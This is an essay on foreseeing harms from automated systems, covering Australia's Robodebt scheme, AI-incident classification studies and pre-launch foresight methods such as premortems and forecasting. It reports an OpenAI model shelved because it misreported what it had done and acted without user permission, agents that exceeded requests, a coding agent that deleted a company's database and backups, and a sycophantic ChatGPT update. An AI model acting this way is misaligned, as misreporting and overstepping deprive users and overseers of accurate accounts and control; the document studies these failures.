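### The phrase "unintended consequences"

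Parvin and Pollock argue in *Unintended by Design* that people call such harms "unintended consequences" to dismiss vital ethical and political concerns. They trace the phrase to Merton and draw on feminist studies of technology.

De Zwart noted that calling a harm "unintended" lets the public suppose it was a surprise. People may then discuss how to predict such harms better without ever asking who objected or who stood to gain. This is a good reason to distrust the word on its own, but some harms do surprise the people responsible. It is more useful to state who failed to foresee what, and when. Australia's Robodebt scheme left enough records to attempt this.

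### Robodebt

Robodebt ran from 2015 to 2019 and was meant to recover welfare overpayments. It was rule-based automation, not machine learning, and its central calculation was a division that anyone could do by hand. It is relevant because the government used software to apply a bad proxy to hundreds of thousands of people with very little human checking. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, made 57 recommendations.

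*RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reprints the commission's overview, explains how Robodebt worked. Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office held only the totals employers had reported, often for a whole year. Robodebt spread each total evenly over the period it covered and compared the average with what the person had declared. Anyone whose average was higher than their declared income had to explain the difference or face a debt, with a possible 10% penalty.

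Suppose someone earns $1,000 a fortnight for half a year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly declaring no income (all sums here are in Australian dollars). The $13,000 averages out at $500 a fortnight over the year. Under a simplified rule that withdraws 50 cents of benefit for every dollar earned above $100, the system would find an overpayment of:

(500 − 100) × 0.5 × 13 = $2,600

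With the penalty, this person would owe $2,860 despite having received exactly the right amount.

Before Robodebt, staff had used averaging in limited circumstances. They manually reviewed only about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year and asked employers for details where necessary. Robodebt initially targeted 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years and left recipients to disprove the debts. Some had to account for pay from five years earlier, although the government had told them on its website to keep payslips for only six months.

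### Who knew before the launch

The Department of Human Services (DHS) paid benefits and designed the scheme, while the Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for policy and legislation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) traces the early warnings through both departments.

In July 2014 a DHS lawyer worried about the accuracy of the debts and suggested that letters mention a possible debt without giving a figure. The official developing the idea wrote that this "would appear to defeat the purpose". By December, DHS staff had calculated that averaging increased debts by 13%.

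DSS had stronger objections. On 7 November 2014 David Mason, a policy official, advised a colleague that averaging was not consistent with the legislation. He wrote that some debts would be too high and that he could not see how the government would defend them in a tribunal or court. Another official passed the concerns on to several colleagues, including Serena Wilson, who soon became the deputy secretary for social security. On 18 December a DSS lawyer sent a one-sentence opinion to the colleague who had consulted Mason, saying that debts based on averaging "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework".

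According to LSJ, the Royal Commission found no evidence that DSS passed the November advice to DHS at the time. Two DSS officials later testified that they had thought the idea was laughable, or bad enough to make them want to swear, but they had not told DHS.

In February 2015 DHS sent Scott Morrison, the social services minister, and Marise Payne, the human services minister, a document reporting DSS's view that the scheme needed new legislation. Morrison agreed that the departments should work on the necessary changes. But by 3 March the proposal for Cabinet no longer mentioned averaging and stated that no legislation was required. A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March.

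The two inquiries disagree about what officials believed at this point. The Royal Commission thought it "not credible" that anyone closely involved believed the plan had fundamentally changed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a DHS manager, Mark Withnell, had engaged in corrupt conduct by deliberately misleading DSS officials, telling them that the scheme would not involve averaging. It cleared Morrison, who had 51 budget proposals in his portfolio and relied on his department's assurance about the law. If the anti-corruption commission is right, people inside DHS anticipated the harm but Cabinet did not, because officials had left the problem out of the proposal.

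### Warnings after the launch

DHS had another warning from pilots in 2015. Only about 40% of the people it wrote to made contact, so most debts would rest on averaging alone. From September 2016 the government sent 20,000 notices a week, and by late January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online scheme.

Further warnings came from many directions:

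- In December 2016 the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, wrote to the human services minister that averaging was producing inaccurate debts. Over that month and the next, the press reported demonstrably wrong debts and a young man's suicide.
- In 2017 a senior DHS lawyer, Mark Gladman, raised concerns about the scheme, as he later told the inquiry, according to InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice ‘lame, unconvincing’* (2023).
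- Members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals set aside debts because averaging could not prove them. DHS corrected those cases and otherwise ignored the rulings, which the tribunal did not publish.
- In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz gave DSS draft advice that averaging was not permissible. The department never had it finalised or acted on it.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, could have stopped the scheme's defenders in 2017. But DSS gave him a new in-house opinion, which cited no legislation or case law, that averaging was acceptable as a last resort. When he pressed for earlier advice, officials gave him the 2014 opinion and falsely claimed that DHS had since changed the process. He reported in April that the scheme's debts were accurate based on the available information, and ministers cited his report against their critics. The National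 Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman.

The government stopped using averaging as the sole basis for debts in November 2019, after the Solicitor-General advised that averaging could not establish a debt without further evidence. The Federal Court judgment *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026) put the unlawful debts at at least $1.763 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them and later refunded the money.

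Refunds could not undo the rest of the harm. The judgment refers to many documented deaths connected to a Robodebt. Mothers of people who died by suicide after receiving debt notices gave evidence to the Royal Commission, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* recounts.

An initial settlement distributed about $112 million in 2022, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. After the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence, the government agreed to pay another $475 million, and the court approved the new settlement in June 2026. It also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness because of a victim's death. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. The budget package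 that contained Robodebt was supposed to save $1.7 billion over five years.

### A model that OpenAI did not release

Organisations sometimes do act on a warning. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) cites a September 2026 Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI was scrapping the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over concerns its researchers had raised during internal testing.

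Zeff (2026), in the Journal's *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways, according to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. It was not always honest about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, sometimes using outside tools even when this might be unsafe. It was also better than earlier models at completing difficult tasks without help, so OpenAI gave up a valuable improvement by scrapping the release.

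The warning was easier to act on than the one OpenAI had received about ChatGPT in 2025, when testers were uneasy but the numbers were favourable. With GPT-6.1 Astra, the tests themselves revealed specific faults, which OpenAI could compare with the predecessor's behaviour.

OpenAI also had less to lose than the Australian government. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two more models the week before. An agent that misreports its own work is also a worse product. The warnings about Robodebt, by contrast, threatened the savings that were the scheme's purpose.

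The decision not to deploy GPT-6.1 Astra was reasonable given the test results, but it means nobody will find out how much harm the model would have done. Organisations that heed a warning usually can't find out whether it was correct.

### How many warnings are false alarms?

Most large projects draw warnings from someone, so finding one after a failure proves little by itself. Hindsight bias also makes the warning look clearer than it was. The warning means more if people rarely gave similar ones about projects that turned out well.

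Suppose that 20 of 1,000 launches cause serious harm. The figures below are invented, but they show why the kind of warning matters.

| | Among 20 harmful launches | Among 980 harmless launches | Share of warned launches that cause harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any expression of concern | 18 | 294 | 6% |
| A specific written warning from an expert | 12 | 20 | 38% |

An inquiry that examined only the harmful launches would find that somebody had expressed concern in 18 out of 20, and might conclude that organisations nearly always know of the danger beforehand. But cancelling every launch that worried somebody would also stop 294 harmless ones. Kroll and colleagues studied disasters, so they cannot show how often such warnings are wrong. Measuring that would require the files of projects that went well, which inquiries rarely have a reason to open.

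There were also reasons to doubt the warnings about Robodebt. DHS staff had read one section of the Social Security Act as permitting averaging. Welfare agencies had used the method for more than 30 years, apparently with few overestimates and hardly any complaints. After talking to the department's lawyers, DHS staff thought that the risk of wrong debts already existed and that reviews and appeals dealt with it. This resembles Vaughan's normalization of deviance, because a flaw that had seemed tolerable when officers checked each case became the basis for a scheme that removed most of the checking.

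In 2021 Justice Murphy, who approved the first settlement, wrote that ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable. He saw little evidence that they actually knew the scheme was unlawful, and thought a "stuff-up" was usually a better explanation than a conspiracy. Both later inquiries found deliberate deception, so his view looks too generous to some officials. But the National Anti-Corruption Commission also blamed the DHS compliance branch's "profound ignorance" of social security law, a rushed timetable and pressure from a senior manager.

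Mason's advice in November 2014 was credible. He worked in the department responsible for the legislation, identified the exact conflict with the law, and predicted that a tribunal would not uphold the debts. The lawyer's opinion in December was more tentative but supported his. Checking would have taken only one more legal opinion. The anti-corruption commission thinks competent independent legal advice would very likely have stopped Cabinet from approving the scheme without new legislation, and perhaps from approving it at all. A warning can justify getting another legal opinion even if it is probably wrong, although cancelling a whole project requires stronger evidence.

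In 2014 officials foresaw inaccurate debts that the government could not defend, and damage to the departments' reputations. Their advice did not mention suicide. By January 2017 the press had reported a suicide, and many people had come forward with wrong debts. Beach wrote that if the lack of a legal basis was not clear in March 2015, it "certainly became clear by 2017". The claim that organisations know about hazards and carry on therefore fits the last three years of Robodebt much better than its approval by Cabinet.

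Several of the Royal Commission's recommendations would make such warnings harder to lose. The Commission proposed that departments finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they had not, and that the tribunal's successor publish important first-instance welfare decisions. It also recommended that any legal advice on whether a proposal needs new legislation be given to Cabinet with the proposal. The government has since adopted this last rule, so an official hiding a legal problem from ministers would now also have to withhold the advice.

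## Which mechanisms dominate

Robodebt left enough records to reconstruct who knew what and when, but most AI incidents leave only a few news stories. Researchers who want to know which causes are common therefore have to classify hundreds of incidents from press reports. Of four recent studies that did this, two seem to contradict each other, since one found technical failure to be the leading cause of harm and the other found it to be a fairly small one.

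### Two counts of technical failure

Hoffmann classified a random sample of 200 incidents from the AI Incident Database by six mechanisms. Three involve someone who intends harm and designs a system to cause it, misuses an ordinary system or attacks one. The other three are unintentional: AI failures, failures of human oversight, and "integration harm", in which a system works as intended but causes harm in the setting where it is used. An incident could count under several mechanisms.

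AI failure was the most common cause, accounting for 89 of the 200 incidents (44.5%). A random sample of this size has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Another 48 involved deliberate harm, but the reports did not show whether the system was built to do harm or was built for something else and misused. Hoffmann concludes that most incidents were unintentional, but the study treated borderline cases as unintentional unless there was evidence to the contrary.

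Jiao and colleagues gave each of their 1,331 incidents involving children a single code, for the failure closest to the harm:

- human, organisational and deployment context: 779 (59%)
- misuse: 297 (22%)
- technical failure: 196 (15%)
- privacy and data handling: 59 (4%)

The largest group includes 398 violations of "contextual norms", in which a system broke expectations about matters such as safety, consent or suitability for a child's age. Another 227 incidents breached rules or regulations, and 146 involved designs that encouraged children to rely too much on a system or treat it as a person.

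The two samples hardly overlap. All of Hoffmann's incidents came from the AI Incident Database, but only 47 of Jiao's did, and another 1,143 of Jiao's came from a monitor run by the OECD. A third of Jiao's incidents concerned sexualised images or the sexual exploitation of minors, which seldom result from a malfunction.

The sources also use different categories. In 2023 Snapchat's chatbot discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Jiao and colleagues treat this as a violation of contextual norms, not a defect in the model. It would probably count as an AI failure under Hoffmann's definition, which covers errors, malfunctions and biased output, since Hoffmann's examples include chatbots that threatened users.

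The rule a study uses for incidents with multiple causes can by itself make one mechanism look much more common than another. Suppose that 30 of 100 incidents involve only a model error, 30 involve only a bad deployment decision, and 40 involve both. A researcher who counts every cause will find 70 model errors and 70 bad decisions. A researcher who assigns each incident a single cause, and picks the deployment decision whenever both are present, will find 30 model errors and 70 bad decisions.

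Picking the single closest cause is also hard. Jiao and colleagues coded the handcuffing at Kenwood High School as a technical failure, although they attribute its severity to the procedure around the software. The principal reported the alert after reviewers had cancelled it, so a coder with the full timeline could reasonably have put the case in the deployment group.

Jiao's team measured how well its coders agreed on 150 incidents before they discussed their differences. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, they scored 0.67 for the type of failure. Researchers conventionally want more than 0.80 before drawing firm conclusions, and the team calls these findings provisional. The coders had the most trouble telling norm violations from breaches of rules, and malicious use from merely improper use. Since each of these pairs falls within one group, the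 group totals may be more reliable than the figures for individual types within each group.

The sexual cases are a larger source of uncertainty. The coders attributed 138 of them to norm violations and 78 to breaches of rules, but only 100 to malicious use. People generally make such images on purpose, so another team might have classified the first two groups, 216 cases in total, as misuse. The deployment group would then fall to 563 cases and misuse would rise to 513.

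Despite these differences, more than half of the incidents in both samples had a main cause other than technical failure. Hoffmann counted every mechanism in each incident and found no AI failure in 111 of the 200. Misuse and deliberate harm also make up similar shares of the two samples, at least 24% of Hoffmann's and 22% of Jiao's.

### Systems that workers did not want

*The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2026) attributes 179 of 214 workplace incidents (83.6%) to design, specifically to systems whose traits differed from those workers wanted.

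The team asked 202 workers which traits an AI system should have for tasks they knew well, using 12 pairs of opposites such as practical and imaginative. The team then used GPT-5, an OpenAI model, to identify from news reports which incidents in the AI Incident Database had occurred at work and which tasks they involved. For each trait, GPT-5 also judged whether the system had shown the opposite of what the worker needed, and whether the incident would still have occurred if it hadn't. An incident counted as a mismatch if it would not have occurred without at least one of these unwanted traits.

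This makes the category very broad. The most common mismatch, found in 59% of the cases where a task featured in an incident, was a "basic" system where workers wanted a "precise" one. The instructions to GPT-5 described basic as "fast and simple even if less perfect", which fits almost any system that makes a mistake. In law, the usual complaint was that a system had been too imaginative. One South African legal team, for example, filed court papers citing cases that its AI tool had invented. Calling this a mismatch of traits adds little to the observation that the tool got its facts wrong. Many of these incidents would be AI failures in Hoffmann's scheme.

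The team's choice of incidents also raised the percentage. The team excluded malicious uses and kept only incidents in which GPT-5 had already rated the use of AI in a task as the main source of the trouble. The 179 incidents are 63% of the 286 workplace incidents GPT-5 originally identified.

The checks on GPT-5's coding are weaker than they look. When the team first compared GPT-5's choice of workplace incidents with that of two researchers, agreement was 0.66 on a scale similar to the one Jiao's team used. After the team rewrote the instructions, agreement on the same 100 incidents rose to 0.85. Testing new instructions on the examples that prompted the changes tends to overstate how well they work. To check the traits, the researchers marked whether they agreed with GPT-5's answers, which may have biased them toward agreeing. According to the AI Incident Database, automated classification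 could help handle a growing number of reports if the quality is acceptable. A fairer test would use new incidents and coders who had not seen GPT-5's answers.

De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues also attribute 74% of the mismatches to developers, although their counts (293 of 378) give 77.5%. The larger problem is that the figure is based on a survey of 197 American developers, with no evidence that any of them built the systems involved. The team treated workers and developers as differing when their ratings were more than half a point apart on a five-point scale. Ratings of 3.2 and 3.8 would therefore count as different even though both lean towards the same trait. The rule for attributing a mismatch to developers also refers to opposite preferences, so the result depends on how the team combined the two conditions.

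The survey suggests that developers and workers often want different things from the same tool. In human resources, for example, developers favoured fast decisions, while workers wanted decisions they could explain. This is useful to designers, but it does not establish that developers caused three-quarters of the mismatches.

### Agents that go too far

Wang and colleagues classified 695 incidents involving AI agents into 12 overlapping failure modes. They included only incidents that arose from the interaction between an agent and the people using or encountering it, so their figures cannot show how common these incidents are compared with those that have other causes.

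The most common failure, in 261 incidents, was an agent doing more than the user had asked. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen. In 224 incidents, people could not tell where information had come from or whether anyone had checked it. In 152, nobody noticed an error before it affected later actions or other people. Deloitte, for instance, gave an Australian government department a report with invented references, which an outside academic spotted after publication.

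The study separated incidents in which a user took part in each step (low autonomy) from those in which the agent took the lead (high autonomy). The low-autonomy group was nearly twice as large, so percentages are more informative than counts.

| Failure | Low autonomy (453 incidents) | High autonomy (242 incidents) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent exceeded the request | 170 (38%) | 91 (38%) |
| Unclear source of information | 184 (41%) | 40 (17%) |
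| Error went undetected | 114 (25%) | 38 (16%) |
| Error visible, but no time to stop it | 6 (1%) | 54 (22%) |

The last row has the clearest contrast. One coding agent deleted a company's database and its backups in about nine seconds, too fast for anyone to step in.

A public database can contain only errors that somebody eventually noticed, so the third row does not show that errors are easier to notice when agents have more autonomy. Low-autonomy systems also mostly produce text and images, whose faults can look plausible for a long time, whereas a missing database is hard to overlook. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions about how common each failure is in use, and they point out that the high-autonomy incidents are mostly more recent.

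### What reaches a database

All four studies depend heavily on what journalists choose to cover. According to Booth (2026) in TIME, reports in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and by October 2025 that year's total had passed the total for 2024. AI may be doing more harm, but more people are also using it and more reporters are writing about it.

Selective press coverage can reverse the ranking of harms by frequency. Suppose 1,000 sudden failures and 5,000 slow, undramatic harms occur in a year, and the press reports 10% of the sudden failures and 1% of the slow harms. A database built from those reports will contain 100 sudden failures and 50 slow harms, although slow harms were five times as common.

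Hoffmann suspects that integration harm is under-reported for this reason. Jiao and colleagues are concerned that children's growing dependence on chatbots is also under-reported, because it happens in private and seldom produces an event to report. Their sources are also mostly in English.

Even incidents that do reach the press can be missing. Wang and colleagues compared entries with "agent" in the title in two databases. One had 20, the other had 16, and only six incidents appeared in both. Ecologists use this kind of overlap to estimate animal populations, and the same method gives a rough total here if the databases collect independently:

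20 × 16 ÷ 6 ≈ 53 incidents

Together the two databases held only 30 of them. The real total could be higher, because both databases rely on similar news sources and tend to miss the same events. It could also be lower if the same event appears under a different title in each, which would hide some of the overlap.

The entries also do not measure how much harm occurred. One entry may cover a single event, while another may cover many events from a news investigation. The Kenwood alert led to one student being handcuffed, and Robodebt harmed hundreds of thousands of people, yet each could appear as one incident.

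Press reports are weakest on causes. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) argue that investigators need information that public databases do not systematically collect: records of what an agent did, documentation of the system and details of the tools it used. Even investigators with full access may remain unsure of the cause. When an update made ChatGPT sycophantic in 2025, OpenAI had all its own records and still wrote only that the combined changes "may have played a part". Someone classifying the incident from news stories could have identified the flattery, but not the training signals that may have contributed to it.

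### Knowing how it ended

Coders also know that every case they code ended badly. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimate how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who did not know the result gave a British victory about a one-in-three chance on average, while those told that the British had won put it at more than half. Groups told that a different outcome had occurred rated that outcome more likely instead.

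Fischhoff then asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome. They still gave the reported outcome a higher probability than people who had not been told it. Telling people to ignore the outcome is therefore not enough to remove hindsight bias.

Hindsight bias matters more for some judgments than for others. Whether a chatbot invented a court case is a question of fact, and knowing what happened to the lawyer should not change the answer much. The bias is a bigger problem when judging whether the lawyer's firm should have foreseen the error, which is the sort of question Fischhoff's subjects got wrong. GPT-5's judgments of whether workplace incidents would have occurred without a certain trait fall somewhere in between. They relied on articles by journalists who knew the outcome and had probably arranged the facts to explain it.

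Researchers could reduce the problem by giving coders only the documents that existed at launch, mixing in deployments that went well, and not telling the coders which ones those were. The four studies could not do this because they drew on collections of incidents.

### From incident codes to Merton's factors

None of the four studies coded for Merton's factors. They mostly record what went wrong, whereas Merton asked why decision-makers did not foresee the result. Some of their categories suggest one of his factors, but few are enough to confirm it.

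| Category in the studies | Factors it may conceal |
|---|---|
| AI or technical failure | Error, such as a bad proxy; ignorance, if the designers lacked the facts |
| Failure of human oversight | Error about how reviewers or staff would respond |
| Violation of contextual norms | Error from habit; an urgent interest in launching |
| Breach of rules | Ignorance of the rule; interest; a harm that someone foresaw |
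| Mismatch with workers' wishes | Ignorance of the work; an interest in speed |
| Integration harm | Interest; a composition effect, which Merton's list leaves out |
| Agent exceeding a request, or undetected error | Almost any of them |
| Misuse or attack | Error by the designer about how others would behave |
| Harm by design | None, because the designer wanted the harm |

Basic values and self-defeating predictions have no counterpart in the studies. A database could contain identical entries for a tax official who refuses exceptions on principle and one who is rushing to meet a target.

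A single piece of evidence can change which mechanism seems to explain a harm. Amazon's Flex software managed delivery drivers and dismissed some of them, largely on punctuality, without properly allowing for traffic or weather. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues code this as a mismatch, because human resources staff wanted decisions they could explain and question. On that evidence alone, ignorance of what the staff needed would be a natural explanation. But the study also quotes an engineer who said that Amazon considered Flex a great success "whose benefits far outweigh the collateral damage". That points to interest as the mechanism, and perhaps people at the company knew about the harm and accepted it.

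### Sixteen cases

The next table applies the questions drawn from Merton and de Zwart to sixteen deployments that are better documented than most. Each was chosen because it shows a mechanism clearly, so the number of rows for a factor does not indicate how common that factor is. "Unclear" means the evidence does not establish who knew.

| Case | Could someone have found out beforehand? | Who knew or suspected? | Likeliest main factor |
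|---|---|---|---|
| Kenwood gun alert | Yes, with a short rehearsal | Unclear | Error about staff |
| Waymo in the power cut | Roughly, from fleet and staff numbers | Outside scholars | Ignorance |
| ChatGPT in long conversations | Yes, with a modest number of tests | Unclear | Ignorance |
| Tessa | Yes, with an email | Cass and the researchers each knew part | Ignorance at the charity |
| Care-management algorithm | Yes, from data already in use | Researchers knew of the spending gap | Error: bad proxy |
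| First Epic sepsis model | Partly, with local tests | Unclear | Error: bad proxy and habit |
| Arkansas home care | Yes, by checking a few cases by hand | Unclear | Error in execution |
| Voice checks on English tests | Partly, with a pilot | Unclear | Error about reviewers |
| NarxCare | Probably, by asking doctors | Unclear | Error about doctors |
| Sycophantic ChatGPT | Yes, with a specific test | Testers were uneasy | Interest or error |
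| Facebook's interaction points | Partly, by asking users about comments | An employee had a related worry | Interest |
| Starbucks scheduling | Yes, from its rosters | Unclear | Interest |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Yes, by working through small mistakes | The Council of State saw the need for exceptions | Basic value, with interest |
| Gemini's pictures | Yes, within about an hour | Unclear | Error, perhaps a value |
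| ShotSpotter in Chicago | Roughly, from alerts and officer hours | Unclear | Composition effect |
| Robodebt | Yes, with a legal opinion | Officials in two departments | Harm foreseen by officials, not by Cabinet |

The remaining question is whether a system changed the behaviour it relied on. The evidence on this is best for Facebook's formula, and the Dutch risk models had a related problem. Internal documents from OpenAI or Google could still change which factor seems most likely in those companies' rows.

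No row has chance, in Merton's sense of a result that nobody could have predicted, as its main factor. That is suspicious, because inquiries and lawsuits concentrate on harms that somebody might have prevented, and hindsight makes the missing check look obvious. The second column also understates the work needed to find a harm in advance. Suppose a team can think of 200 plausible checks, each taking a day, and only one would reveal the coming harm. Afterwards, it seems that one day of work would have been enough, but without knowing which check mattered, the team would have had to budget for up to 200 days.

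### What can be ranked

AI failure in Hoffmann's broad sense is the most common of the six mechanisms among incidents in the AI Incident Database, and its lead is too large to be a result of sampling error. Technical failure alone probably does not explain most reported incidents, since two studies with different samples and rules both support that conclusion. Deliberate harm and misuse account for a substantial minority, so the total number of incidents is a poor measure of how often well-meant deployments go wrong. For agents, a lack of time to intervene is far more characteristic of high-autonomy incidents than of others. High-autonomy incidents make up 54 of the 60 examples, a large enough share that the contrast would remain even if many examples were miscoded.

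Nobody can yet rank Merton's factors. Error is a reasonable guess for the dominant one, since bad proxies, careless reuse and mistaken expectations about staff could all produce the failures recorded in the databases. But ignorance and haste could produce many of the same failures, and only evidence of what the decision-makers knew can distinguish the three.

Composition effects and feedback loops are even harder to rank. No single late call, for example, would have revealed the slower emergency response in Chicago. A database organised around individual events will contain few such harms, however common they are.

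## Foreseeing harm before launch

A team that can think of 200 plausible checks but has time for only ten must choose without knowing how the launch will turn out. Foresight practices are organised methods for making that choice, ranging from a short meeting to a legally required assessment.

Researchers have held these practices to very different standards. Most studies count the harms people think of, or ask people whether the exercise was useful. Fewer check whether the predictions came true, and almost none compare how much harm followed with and without the practice. More ideas need not mean less harm, because people also have to take an idea seriously and then change the plan. Suppose a team has a 40% chance of thinking of a particular harm, a 50% chance of taking it seriously if it does, and a 30% chance of then changing the plan. The chance that it prevents the harm is:

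40% × 50% × 30% = 6%

A practice that makes the team 30% more likely to think of the harm raises the first figure from 40% to 52%, and the result from 6% to 7.8%. A rule that doubled the last figure would raise the result to 12%. These figures are invented, but Robodebt shows why the last step matters. Officials had thought of the unlawful debts, and some took them seriously, yet the scheme went ahead.

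### Premortems

In a premortem, a team imagines that its project has already failed and tries to explain why. Collins's *The premortem* describes the method as the psychologist Gary Klein set it out in 2007. The leader presents the plan, then announces that it has failed spectacularly. Everyone writes down every reason they can think of, including those they would normally keep to themselves out of politeness. They take turns reading out one reason at a time until they have recorded them all, and the project manager uses the list to strengthen the plan.

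In one of Klein's examples, a team was writing software for air campaign planners. A previously silent member pointed out that the algorithms would not run efficiently on laptops in the field. The developers then used a shortcut they had known about but had been reluctant to mention.

Premortems owe much of their reputation to Klein's claim, in *Performing a Project Premortem*, that imagining that an event has already happened makes people 30% better able to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes". Klein cited a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. According to Collins, they found that people gave about 30% more reasons when they imagined an event as certain than when they imagined it as possible. They did not assess whether the reasons were any good, so their results don't support the word "correctly".

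Later experiments mostly measured confidence. In 2010 Veinott, Klein and Wiggins asked 178 university students to assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. A premortem lowered their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its pros and cons, or its cons alone. *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) reported a similar drop among 53 students who considered a university's response to a security breach. In a second experiment, with 43 students, groups and individuals did about equally well. A drop in confidence helps if the plan is worse than people think, but imagining failure would probably make people doubt a sound plan too.

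An experiment published by Gallop and colleagues in 2016 came closer to checking ideas against reality. They gave 101 experienced programme managers and engineers 45 minutes to identify the risks of fitting a new type of fuse to a torpedo. The scenario came from a real project, so the judges knew which unexpected problems had occurred. Teams that held a premortem identified more of those problems than teams that brainstormed, and more risks that an expert panel rated both creative and plausible. However, participants shared ideas within teams of four to six, so the effective sample size was only 17 to 25 teams.

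There is also a little evidence about performance. Teams drawn from 52 army cadets carried out six timed field exercises, half of them after a premortem and half after a standard military review of the plan. They committed fewer fouls after a premortem and took no longer. But these were short tasks with immediate results, and harm from a deployment may take months to appear.

People can also use a premortem to excuse themselves in advance. In *Problems with Premortems*, Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2021) ran four studies in which 2,345 people predicted sports results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Premortems reduced overconfidence, but they also led people to blame more of the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather. Participants who did them were no more likely to take action to improve their results. A deployment team might similarly list hackers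 and careless users as causes of failure and leave out its own choice of proxy. Teams may be less prone to this than individuals, since one member can suspect a fault in another's work.

### Analogies and forecasts

A team can also ask how similar projects turned out. In a method called structured analogies, experts list past situations that resemble the present one, rate how similar each is and note how it ended. Someone else then derives a forecast from their answers. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tested this on eight conflicts whose outcomes were known. Unaided experts were right 32% of the time, little better than guessing, while forecasts from structured analogies were right 46% of the time. The figure rose to 60% among experts who had thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Those experts may already have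 known more, so the whole difference cannot be attributed to the method.

Waymo's planners, for example, might have thought of emergency phone lines, which can cope with ordinary days but still jam in a disaster. But Green and Armstrong's experts chose from a short list of possible outcomes, which a team looking for unknown harms doesn't have. Role-play may suit some of these problems better. In related tests, forecasts by people who acted out the parties to a conflict were right 62% of the time.

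The best evidence on forecasting accuracy comes from tournaments in which participants assign probabilities to future events and organisers score them once the outcomes are known. Mellers et al. (2014) studied a two-year tournament on world politics and found that training in probability, working in teams, and grouping the best forecasters together all improved forecasts. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen et al., 2016) found that less than an hour of training improved accuracy by 6 to 11%.

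The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and what happened, so a lower score is better. Somebody who always gave 55% to the outcome that occurred would score about 0.20 (0.45²). Improving that score by 10% would be equivalent to always giving the outcome about 57%. The gain is small, but it took only an hour to achieve, and the researchers measured it against real events.

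A good forecast could estimate the chance of a hidden hazard, the number missing from the earlier calculation about pilots. But someone must think of a hazard before anyone can forecast it, and forecasters are hard to assess when harms are rare. If one forecaster gives each of 50 launches a 2% chance of serious harm and another gives each a 4% chance, the first expects one harmful launch and the second expects two, a difference so small that luck could easily hide which of them is right.

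Cost is becoming less of an obstacle to forecasting harms. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that AI systems have probably matched superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, on a standard set of questions. One system, Cassi, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. A deployer could use a similar system to put rough probabilities on hundreds of possible harms, although it may be less accurate about a new product than about the benchmark questions.

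Forecasts of AI capabilities have a mixed record. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found the median forecast almost exactly right on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems (40% predicted, 40.7% achieved), but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the median forecast was that the best score would rise from 24.5% to 60% during 2025, but it reached 72.6%. An assessment that relies on a model's lack of skill to prevent harm may therefore be out of date within a year of launch.

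### Predicting how people will respond

Several of the earlier harms arose because designers misjudged how staff or users would behave, and experts on behaviour do not always predict it better. Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope (2018) asked 208 academics to predict how 15 incentives would affect people's effort at a dull typing task. The average of their forecasts was close to the results and was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. Senior academics did no better than junior ones, and non-experts ranked the incentives about as well as the academics did.

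A larger study by Katherine Milkman and colleagues (2021) was less encouraging. It tested 54 programmes meant to get more than 61,000 members of an American gym chain to exercise more. Nearly half of the programmes increased visits, but independent judges, including behavioural scientists, could not predict which would work best. Predicting this may have been harder because many of the programmes were similar and many other things in a person's life affect how often they go to the gym.

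A team planning a deployment should therefore collect several independent predictions and average them before anyone discusses them, since the most senior person's guess is probably no better than the rest. Where the harm depends on a response that is easy to observe, the team should observe that response. Even a panel of behavioural scientists might not have guessed that the principal at Kenwood would miss a cancellation message.

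### Scenarios

Forecasters have to assign probabilities, while scenario writers only describe futures that could happen. Scenarios are therefore useful early on, when a team does not yet know which questions to ask, but nobody can score them as right or wrong the way a tournament scores forecasts.

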